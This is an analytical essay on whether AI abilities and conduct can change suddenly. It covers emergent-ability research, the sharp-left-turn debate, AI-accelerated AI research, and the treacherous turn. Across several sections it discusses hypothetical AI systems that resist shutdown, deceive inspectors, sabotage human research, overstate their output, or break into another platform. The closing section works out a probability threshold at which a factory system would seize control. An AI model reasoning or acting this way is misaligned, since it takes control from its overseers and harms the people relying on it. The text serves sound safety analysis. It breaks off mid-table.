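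The average share of actions that users approve can fall gradually even when each user's change is sudden, since one setting can take a user from approving every action to approving none. This is much less dangerous when people decide separately. If 1,000 factory managers let the system act without approval at different times over a year, the vendor can learn from burned-out motors in the first 20 factories. An update that reaches every factory on the same night removes that chance. Staging therefore has to limit how many copies of a system gain a permission at once, as well as how much each copy may do.

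Staging also requires developers to control access, and that control can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into another company's platform. Developers who publish a model's weights give up much of this control, because anyone who downloads the weights can connect the model to any tools they like.

Each stage must also last long enough for its effects to appear. If a faster line takes three weeks to wear out a bearing, a one-week trial will show the extra pumps but not the damage.

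## How abruptly abilities appear

Staged trials work best if a model that lacks a dangerous ability in one trial still lacks it, or nearly does, in the next. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made that assumption look doubtful by collecting dozens of "emergent" abilities, meaning abilities that were absent in small language models but present in large ones. On arithmetic problems that included adding three-digit numbers, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as their training computation grew many times over, but the 13-billion-parameter version did far better. Another family of models, LaMDA, showed the same jump at 68 billion parameters.

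Jumps like these make forecasting hard. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested changing it. PaLM, a later and larger model, did better than guessing without that change. Wei and colleagues also warned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data can give smaller models the same ability.

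### Jumps that come from the scoring

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each part of an answer right with probability $p$, and the answer has $L$ parts. If the score counts only perfect answers, then

$$P(\text{perfect answer}) \approx p^L.$$

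Even if the chance $p$ of getting each step right rises smoothly as models grow, the chance $p^L$ of getting all $L$ steps right stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. For example, the factory system might need 50 steps to replace a bankrupt supplier, and one mistake could be enough to spoil the result.

| Reliability per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of finishing the task |
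|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

The middle column improves steadily, while the last one looks like an ability that came from nowhere.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. They also gave the models many more problems and found that even small models sometimes got the whole answer right, which the earlier tests had too few problems to detect. In the 50-step example, a system that is 90% reliable per step has about a 60% chance of failing all of 100 attempts, so its developer could easily record the ability as absent.

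Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the jumps that other researchers had reported in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model's top choice is correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers under a different rule, its jumps vanished. They could check only LaMDA, whose answers were public, so the jumps in other models might not all vanish.

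The finding does not put to rest the worry about unpredictable new abilities in larger models, although Schaeffer suggests that it perhaps could in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Many real tasks, such as filling an order or breaking into a building, use the harsh scoring rule, because a few wrong steps can ruin the whole attempt. If a break-in takes 50 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from about 1 in 200 to 3 in 5. The consequences change abruptly even though the skill improves smoothly.

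When improvement is smooth, people who measure the steps separately can see the change coming and estimate when it will arrive. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Real systems can also notice and correct mistakes. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and a new checking tool lets it repair half its errors, its per-step reliability rises to 97.5% and its chance of finishing rises from 8% to 28%. A forecast based on the model alone would miss this because the weights have not changed.

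### Jumps that survive better scoring

Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that right-or-wrong scoring also hides gradual changes in a model's probabilities.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested that answer by tracking models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. It measured whether a model chose the correct option and also the probability the model gave to that option, which is a smoother score. Both measures stayed flat until the model's error at predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level, and then both improved.

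Some thresholds also come from limits on what a network can compute. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing how the task is scored does not make a network with too few layers succeed.

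### Identical training runs with different results

Researchers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive, so they can mistake luck for a threshold size at which an ability appears. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in chance factors such as their random starting weights.

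At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The chance of a model landing in the successful group rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once that group included more than half the models.

Suppose the chance that a trained model has a certain ability is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. A company that trains one model of each size might see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability requires the third size. A rival with different luck would get the ability at the smallest size. Both companies would be mistaking a gradual rise in probability for a sharp threshold.

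The real threshold in these experiments came much earlier, at three layers. No network with fewer layers learned to add longer numbers, and the two groups appeared abruptly at that depth, well before most models succeeded. So a model can succeed at a size where the typical model fails, and a developer who trains one small model and finds that it lacks an ability can't conclude that other models of that size lack it too.

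The two groups also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong score with a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last layer to random values 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news articles and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, almost all the models failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, some models scored near zero, while others matched or exceeded the 25% score expected from guessing. When exam questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all the models reached about the guessing score. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reliably reached it with 10% exam questions.

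Their overall error on the training text varied smoothly across the 80 runs, with no sign of two groups. If this also holds for much larger models, a developer could see a training run go exactly as planned and still not know which abilities it had produced.

### Random moments in Pythia

Chance also affects *when* an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved checkpoints throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs with different random starting weights at each size. Every run lasted 143,000 steps, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart (0.7% of the run) after the early part of training.

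The tasks were simple. In one, the model read a string of digits ending in 9, then the same string without its last digit, and had to predict the 9. In others, it had to repeat the second half of a word it had seen earlier, continue a numbered list, or predict "Mary" rather than "John" at the end of a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present once the correct continuation was the model's most likely prediction.

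Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at such different points in training that size alone could not predict when a particular run would succeed.

In each run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very small, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this, because probability also reflects partial progress. But the result is compatible with the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found when they compared finished models of different sizes. An average over many abilities and many runs can rise smoothly even if each ability appears abruptly.

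### What changed inside the models

Baherwani and colleagues traced the leaps to *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between words. A transformer has many attention heads. When it processes a word, each head gives a weight to every word so far, with the weights adding up to 1, and collects information from those words in proportion. If $S$ is the table of weights and $V$ the information available at each word, the head's output is

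$$\text{output} = SV.$$

The table $S$ is the head's attention pattern. Before a model could copy, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. At the next checkpoint, one put most of its weight on the previous word and another on the word to copy.

A change that coincides with a new ability may not be its cause, so the researchers tested this directly. They ran the last checkpoint without the ability on the same text. One head at a time, they replaced $S$ with the pattern $S'$ from the next checkpoint and left everything else unchanged, including $V$. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. When they replaced the patterns of the top 16 heads together, the older checkpoint gained the ability.

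The older checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. Replacing fewer heads had a weaker effect, so the ability depended on several heads. The researchers picked the heads that helped most on the same example they used for the test, which makes the transplant look as effective as possible. But if none of the patterns had been useful, no choice of heads would have worked.

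To find out why attention patterns appear so abruptly, researchers trained small transformers on a puzzle with a known solution. The network sees 16 random bits. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and the network has to discover which three out of 560 possible sets. Finding two of the bits doesn't help, because without the third the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The network's error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time it found another set. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right bits from the start, it learned almost immediately, without the plateaus.

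Longer inputs made the search much harder. With 32 bits instead of 16, the network learned little beyond the simplest patterns in 10,000 steps. In a second puzzle, doubling the length multiplied the time the network took to learn the rule, even though the rule stayed the same. An agent that has to find the two lines that matter in a long log may face a similar search, in which case some of its abilities would appear late and abruptly.

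Baherwani and colleagues measured each ability on a single example. When they tried several examples of copying, the same model learned them at different times, so a test with hundreds of examples would show a more gradual rise than the single-example curves do. The examples still shared many heads: in the largest model, the top 16 heads for different examples overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads chosen at random.

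*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes another comparison of training runs that also makes training look less random. Abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially. Even at similar stages, the same ability could appear thousands of steps earlier in one run than in another. A developer could therefore have a fair idea of the order in which abilities will appear and still misjudge when any one of them will.

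### Gradual mechanisms behind abrupt behaviour

Barez and colleagues warn that a model's behavior can change suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. Their main example is the *induction head*, which lets a model continue a pattern it has just seen. After reading "A B C A B", a model with working induction heads predicts "C".

This takes two heads working in sequence, and neither can do it alone. The first labels each word with the word before it, so C gets the label "came after B". When the model reaches the second B, the other head, called an induction head, finds the word with that label, C, and raises the probability that C comes next.

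Catherine Olsson and colleagues, whose experiments the review describes, looked for when in training this ability arises. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th word of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from the extra text. In their models, this gain grew sharply in a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion words of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. The overall training error showed only a small bump.

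The researchers also changed the network's design to build in the first of the two steps. Single-layer models, which otherwise never learn to use context in this way, then learned to do so, and deeper models learned it earlier. This is better evidence than removing the heads from a trained model, because it shows that the mechanism's formation affects when the ability appears.

However, Barez and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour slowly. Their contributions added up, and only the total effect on the model's predictions was sharp. The arithmetic of prediction makes this possible. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and $z$ is the combined push of all its heads towards the right one. Then

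$$P(\text{right word}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If $z$ rises steadily from −5 to 5, the probability goes from 0.7% to 99.3%. Almost half of that gain comes in the middle fifth of the rise, when $z$ goes from −1 to 1 and the probability goes from 27% to 73%.

So even a continuous measure like probability can exaggerate how abrupt a change is. The Pythia results could exaggerate it too. The transplants show that important attention patterns changed between two checkpoints, but the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the patterns may have taken anywhere from ten steps to nine hundred to form.

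Gradual change inside a model can also come long before any change in behaviour. In *grokking*, a network memorises its training examples early and learns to solve new ones much later. For networks learning modular addition, a type of arithmetic, accuracy on new examples stays near chance for thousands of steps after memorisation, then rises sharply. Researchers identified the general method the finished networks used, looked for it in earlier checkpoints, and found that it had been developing throughout the period of near-chance accuracy. The figures from these experiments don't transfer to ordinary language-model training, which differs in many ways, including the amount of data and how often the model sees it.

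Developers could therefore, in principle, monitor the mechanism and get a warning before the behaviour changes. But nearly all the successes that Barez and colleagues found were retrospective. Researchers knew which ability had appeared, worked out its mechanism, and then looked for that mechanism in older checkpoints. A developer worried about an ability that no model has yet shown doesn't know what mechanism to look for.

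A more practical way to forecast an ability is to train small models further on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size than it otherwise would. Researchers measured how much that size shifted with different amounts of extra training, and used this to predict whether the ability would be present in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This gives useful advance warning of abilities that someone has thought to test.

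### From single abilities to whole models

Progress in AI often follows a smooth line, even though single abilities may arrive in leaps. Barez and colleagues discuss one explanation, which is that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly and at a different time. If there are 1,000 equally important skills, each leap moves the average by only 0.1%.

The research group Epoch AI publishes such an average, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale of general ability. The best score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and by about 14 points a year afterwards. The table compares the scores of some record-setting models with the trend line at their release dates.

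| Model | Release | Score | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

The last score comes from *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026. The trend line uses only models released by June, so it forecasts Claude Fable 5.2's score without using it. The model scored six points above the forecast, equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate. Its score was at the very top of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of such scores to fall.

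One score at the edge of that range could be luck, but the previous record, 169 by GPT-6 Astra, was also above the line. The group soon reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. Two companies reaching the same level within weeks makes it more likely that progress has sped up. It's too early to tell whether this is a lasting change of pace or a single step up, and the index doesn't show whether the cause is AI's growing share of AI research or something else.

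An average can show a jump when one change improves many abilities at once. The clearest case in the table is the arrival of reasoning models. o1-mini beat the best earlier model by 6.6 points, a gain that would have taken more than a year at the previous rate. Anyone following the index would have noticed the jump, but only after the model was released.

A jump in one area may barely show on the same index. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath mathematics test, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised version. On the index, Claude Fable 5 was only half a point above the trend. The jump looks larger partly because of which models are compared, since Anthropic released several others in between and GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75%.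 Even so, someone who watched only the index would not have expected tier 4 scores to rise so much.

A smooth index is therefore weak evidence that no dangerous ability will appear suddenly, though it is better evidence against a sudden jump in all abilities at once. Because the index dates models by their release, it also can't show how long an ability had existed inside the company before then.

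### How far this carries over to self-models

Copying digits is much simpler than knowing that one is an AI system with an off switch. The Pythia models are tiny by current standards, and Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. They also studied only pretraining, while much of language models' self-knowledge seems to develop in post-training.

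A self-model is made up of many pieces of information. A factory system might learn to recognise its own log entries in one month, learn its limits with suppliers in another, and learn much later that the manager can switch it off. If models learn even different examples of copying at different times, something as broad as a self-model will probably develop unevenly over a long stretch of training. Self-recognition in OLMo grew in stages, which is consistent with this.

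Individual pieces, however, might appear abruptly. To tell whose message it is reading, a model has to find the few signs in a long conversation that identify the writer. This resembles the searches for sparse patterns that ended abruptly in the small networks. The resemblance is only suggestive, because nobody has tracked such an ability in a large model through closely spaced checkpoints and many training runs.

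Dangerous behaviour may also need several components at once, just as a long task needs all its steps. Suppose deceiving an inspector takes five kinds of knowledge, and each is independently available to the system 60% of the time. All five are then available about 8% of the time. At 80% each, this rises to 33%, and at 95% to 77%. The increase is much more gradual than in the 50-step task because only five probabilities are multiplied together. But if four of the five are already reliable and the last is missing, the combination will appear as suddenly as the last one does.

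I think the role of chance is the finding most likely to hold in large models, at least for abilities near the limit of what a model that size can learn.

Zhao and colleagues found the widest split between success and failure in that region. Companies also train their newest models there, usually with one full run at each size, so they rarely see what a second run would have produced. A developer who wants to know whether a factory system understands its off switch has to test that particular system at several points in its training, because results from a smaller predecessor or a similar system in another laboratory may not apply to it.

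## Whether abilities could suddenly outrun good values

Testing a factory system throughout its training can reveal when it understands its off switch. It is harder to tell whether the system will still let people use the switch in situations unlike the tests. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that an AI's abilities will at some point extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour will not. He called this the "sharp left turn". His argument has three premises:

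1. An AI's abilities will come to work far outside the conditions of its training, well enough for it to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology.
2. The good values that training seemed to give it will not carry over to the new conditions.
3. The change will be fast, so people will have little time to notice and repair the failure.

If all three are true, safety methods that worked on every earlier system could fail on the first system able to threaten the whole world.

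### Why good values might not carry over

Soares argues that capable systems trained on different tasks tend to learn similar ways of thinking accurately, because the same logic and arithmetic apply everywhere. He sees no comparable pressure on them to adopt the goals their developers intended.

Suppose the pump company moves its factory system to another country. If the system is wrong about the local suppliers, parts arrive late and it can correct its beliefs. But if it learned to obey whoever wears a blue jacket, because only the manager wore one at the old factory, late deliveries won't correct that mistake.

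A capable system may also have a reason to drop some trained habits, such as accepting shutdown, since it can't reach most goals if someone switches it off. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from play in video games, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that good behaviour is easy to teach. Then the AI's abilities increase sharply. It keeps the habit of not dismissing bad outcomes as unlikely, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but it starts to resist shutdown. Soares does not count the correct moral answers as much evidence either way, since a system can know what people approve of without pursuing it.

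### The analogy with human evolution

Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both happened to spread their genes. Their human descendants eventually understood genetics and could have tried to spread their genes on purpose, but instead they used condoms to have sex without having children.

Human abilities went far beyond anything that natural selection had tested. People landed on the moon without generations of selection for better rocket engineers. Soares also points out that humans, with their machines, abruptly outdid other animals in flying speed, altitude and the weight they could carry. They did this without redesigning their own brains, so he does not think a sharp left turn requires an AI to improve itself.

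### Pope's reply

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the jump in human abilities to a bottleneck specific to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Its genes pass to the next generation, but they change very slowly.

Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates per second for 20 years:

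$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \times 10^9.$$

Natural selection makes only one update per generation. Even if people pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. These figures are rough, but if they were off by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be 100 times as fast. On this account, brains improved gradually, and human abilities jumped when people began to keep what earlier generations had learned.

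AI developers have no similar store of unused knowledge to draw on, because they already train models on humanity's recorded knowledge. They also put most of their computation into one large training run, whereas in evolution, learning was split among billions of separate individuals and lost when they died.

Pope rejects the analogy for values too. Each modern brain learns from scratch in a world that already has ice cream and contraception, so ancient and modern people resemble two models trained on different data. A single model that behaves differently after release would be more like an ancient human who moved from the savannah to a city.

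For more direct evidence, Pope lists eight methods of shaping a model's behaviour, such as training it on human ratings, and eleven advances in ability, such as a better balance between model size and training data. He does not expect a catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings of a method with an advance, though developers may have to adjust a method after an advance. This is good evidence about ordinary engineering but weaker evidence about a system that directs its own learning, because people chose and checked all eleven advances.

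### Byrnes's middle position

Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) accepts part of each argument. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope's account of human progress leaves out too much. Besides passing ideas on, people select the ones that make sense and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data.

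AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could improve without outside data because the rules determined who had won. In mathematics, a proof checker can similarly determine whether a proof is valid. Nothing similar exists for military strategy or running a company, where people have to judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that released models did not yet select and accumulate ideas in this way to any significant degree. AI has since proved long-standing conjectures, which brings it closer to doing so, at least in mathematics, where a proof checker can replace judgement.

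In place of the evolution analogy, Byrnes tells a story about a designer named Ev who built the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted people to spread their genes, so she gave them drives such as a taste for sweet food. She tested them in Africa and then left. When she returns in 2025, people have the same brains but spend their days playing video games and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. The drives worked as she intended under the conditions she tested, but people then changed those conditions.

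An AI that learned and acted on its own for years could likewise create situations its developers never tested. A factory system that only schedules shifts mostly faces problems like those it was trained on, but a system that invents products, founds companies and learns from the results soon faces choices that nobody considered when training it.

Byrnes also explains why good values might extend further than abilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to achieve it. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he opposes making one. A model can therefore learn people's preferences about things that nobody can do yet. If people stay involved at every step, they can clarify those preferences as new options appear. Byrnes sees the danger in systems that choose what to learn and build on it with little supervision.

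### The remaining disagreement

Pope and Byrnes disagree most about the second premise as it applies to a system that teaches itself. Pope expects such a system to mostly keep its good values, because training a model to act a certain way in one situation makes it more likely to act that way in similar ones, and because people can experiment with self-directed learning while systems are still weak. But Pope considers this kind of learning riskier than AI research done by AI, because a model that refines its own training data might drift away from human values.

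Byrnes is more pessimistic, because many rounds of learning could change a system's concepts as well as its options, and a rule learned under supervision may then no longer have a clear meaning. For example, the factory system might learn never to mislead "the manager" and then reorganise the company so that no single person manages it. Studying current language models cannot settle the question, because people still supervise most of their learning.

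They also disagree about what limits the speed of learning. Pope thinks that an AI would have to gather new data to become competent in a new field, and that observers could monitor this gathering. Byrnes replies that how much a scientist learns from each experiment depends on good judgement, and that existing papers contain plenty of data that nobody has analysed well. Both points apply in the factory. Better judgement would not make a three-week lubricant test finish sooner, but with it the system might need to test only one lubricant instead of ten.

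Even so, Byrnes accepts only a weaker version of the third premise. He expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and expects people to waste that time.

### Self-improvement as a source of speed

The best-known reason to expect a fast change is self-improvement. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the feedback loop that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Pope rejects the evolution analogy but accepts that AI research done by AI could rapidly increase abilities.

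Whether such a loop explodes depends on how its successive steps compare. Let $T$ be the time that AI takes to double the speed of AI research, and suppose each later doubling takes $f$ times as long as the one before. If $f$ is less than 1, the total time for all the doublings is

$$T + fT + f^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-f}.$$

With $T = 12$ months and $f = 0.5$, research would speed up without limit within 24 months, although physical limits would intervene first. With $f = 0.9$, the same process would take ten years. If $f$ is 1 or more, progress still accelerates, but it does not speed up without limit in a finite time.

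The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

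Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But we can't estimate $f$ from a single doubling of pace, so we can't tell from it whether the acceleration will compound. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year, which makes a low $f$ more plausible but isn't a measurement of $f$.

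By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of it. Both can be true because the other parts still take time. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026, but that figure doesn't show how much faster the research as a whole is going.

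On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it with the faster release of four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but did not claim that the self-improvement loop runs without people. The October report covered Argon, the first of the four, so the speed-up may have come later. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant that AI did much of the work, which could be true even if overall speed changed little.

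AI did less well in a direct test of its ability to invent new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which recent models tried to discover a training technique as good as one that people had published but the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computation. AI can therefore speed up research considerably before it can do the most inventive parts alone.

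*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, depicts superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could still meet bottlenecks. The comparison relies on METR's report, so it gives the faster forecasts no independent support.

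All of this evidence is about how fast abilities will grow. Rapid growth would leave less time to correct bad values, but it would not by itself make good values fail.

### Whether an AI would want a better successor

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable AI as people do. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It then uses the same reward to train a more capable successor, which discovers that casting paper clips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the original sees each one as a waste of metal it could have bent.

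The original cannot easily prevent this. It can copy the reward, but its actual values are spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret. Exact copies may not help either, because if the original values only the metal it bends itself, each copy becomes a competitor.

Salib argues that whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to recognise the risk in doing so, and to give a successor its own goals. He expects recognising the risk to come first, because most people can understand it, while few can improve AI and nobody can reliably give an AI the goals they intend. An AI that developed in this order would postpone self-improvement until it could pass on its goals.

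Salib's argument assumes that the AI's self-model represents it as having goals, and that the AI understands a more capable system might have conflicting ones. The AI does not need to know that it is an AI. Salib thinks it would need that knowledge only to improve itself deliberately. Current models know a fair amount about their circumstances, but the argument depends on their knowing their own goals, and their reports about their internal states are unreliable.

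A self-model could therefore slow a dangerous process, whereas Byrnes's old oracle proposal relied on the absence of one for safety. An AI with no information about its goals has no reason to protect them. Salib accepts that people could use such narrow systems to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger.

Salib also predicted that progress would level off at roughly human-level ability, at least if AIs had their way. Anthropic's progress has sped up instead. This does not refute him, because people still direct the research, but it shows that his argument gives little protection while AIs do the research that people assign them. The protection would also be dangerous, because an AI that feared a successor would have reason to resist retraining. Salib suggests that such AIs might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code, and by then people would already have lost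 control of them.

### Why weaker versions might come first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone can build an AI that does something extremely well, someone can usually build one that does it fairly well. The weaker version will be useful, so companies will sell it, and the economy will be changing quickly before the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% recently.

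Christiano also responds to the evolution analogy. Natural selection did not primarily select apes for their ability to invent technology, so a large gain in that ability could remain unused for a long time. AI companies constantly look for useful gains and try to exploit each one as soon as they find it. An easy change that suddenly made AI far more powerful would have to be one that all of them had missed.

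Gradual progress could also spread power. Soares describes the objection that before a small team builds an AI able to kill everyone, a government or another large organisation will have a slightly weaker one and can use it to stop any single AI from taking over. He answers that humans did not give other species time to catch up.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubted that robots need world models, argues in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) that people will change both machines and their surroundings as the machines improve. He expects less intelligent and less hostile machines to come long before a brilliant, malevolent one, and merely annoying machines before those. In the factory, a manager who catches the system overstating its output by 1% can install an independent counter long before any version could conceal an empty warehouse.

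The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's platform in July 2026 fit the expectation that fairly limited failures come before catastrophic ones. But people need time to adapt. If a weak version of a danger appears 24 months before the severe version, and a new safety rule takes 18 months to introduce, the rule arrives six months early. If AI research doubles in speed, the severe version arrives after 12 months and the rule is six months late, even without a sudden jump in ability. The argument also assumes that weaker systems show the same faults as stronger ones, which is false if a system behaves well only while it is weak.

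### What would count against each view

Soares says he could change his mind if he saw either a technical understanding of intelligence that contradicts his picture or systems that pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He cannot specify those levels in advance, and admits that people who are sceptical now may remain so until it is too late. Byrnes's version suggests a more definite test, in which developers could let a system teach itself unfamiliar fields for months in a secure setting, with little supervision, and check whether it still accepts shutdown. If it repeatedly did, that would count against the second premise, though Byrnes doubts that any test before release could give high confidence.

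Pope's view would be weaker if a routine advance in ability made established safety methods useless, or if a system became competent in many new fields without a matching increase in its training data. Christiano would be wrong if world output doubled in one year without first doubling over a four-year period. That evidence would come too late to act on, but an earlier sign would be one company's AI gaining a dangerous ability that its closest rivals almost entirely lacked. Brooks's argument would fail if a severe accident happened without milder ones before it, or if people changed nothing after repeated milder accidents.

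## How conduct could change suddenly while abilities do not

Christiano and Brooks expect weaker AI systems to reveal what could go wrong with stronger ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how they could be wrong in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines that driverless vehicles crash less often over the years as their software gets smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a far more capable system, watch it behave well in every test, and release it, with disastrous results.

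Bostrom calls this a *treacherous turn*. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and it cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it pursues its own goals without warning. Unlike a sharp left turn, this doesn't require a sudden jump in abilities. Suppose the factory system wants to make as many pumps as possible, but the manager limits output to what customers will buy. The system might respect the limit while the manager can switch it off, and ignore the limit once the manager no longer can.

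### What a treacherous turn requires

A system can wait for the right moment only if its goals outlast the wait. If its goals changed with every conversation, it would gain nothing by behaving well now in order to act later. It also needs a model of its own power, which for the factory system includes the off switch and who can reach it. Finally, it has to predict how people would react to a failed attempt, or to signs that it was planning one. Byrnes's self-unaware oracle could not plan in this way.

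In one of Bostrom's cases, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. It might give good advice and earn money until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already too powerful to stop, it does not need to hide anything. In another case, an AI might not care about its own survival because it expects its developers to give the next system a similar goal. It could malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers and makes them trust its successor more.

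### A decision with a threshold

Suppose the factory system will make $C$ pumps if it keeps obeying the manager, $S$ pumps if it takes control of the factory, and $F$ pumps if it tries and fails. If $p$ is its chance of success and it cares only about the expected number of pumps, it will try when

$$pS + (1-p)F > C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C-F}{S-F}.$$

Let obedience yield 60,000 pumps, success 100,000 and failure none, because the manager would switch the system off. The threshold is then 60%.

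| Version | Chance of success | Expected pumps if it tries | Pumps if it obeys | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20,000 | 60,000 | Obeys |
| 2 | 40% | 40,000 | 60,000 | Obeys |
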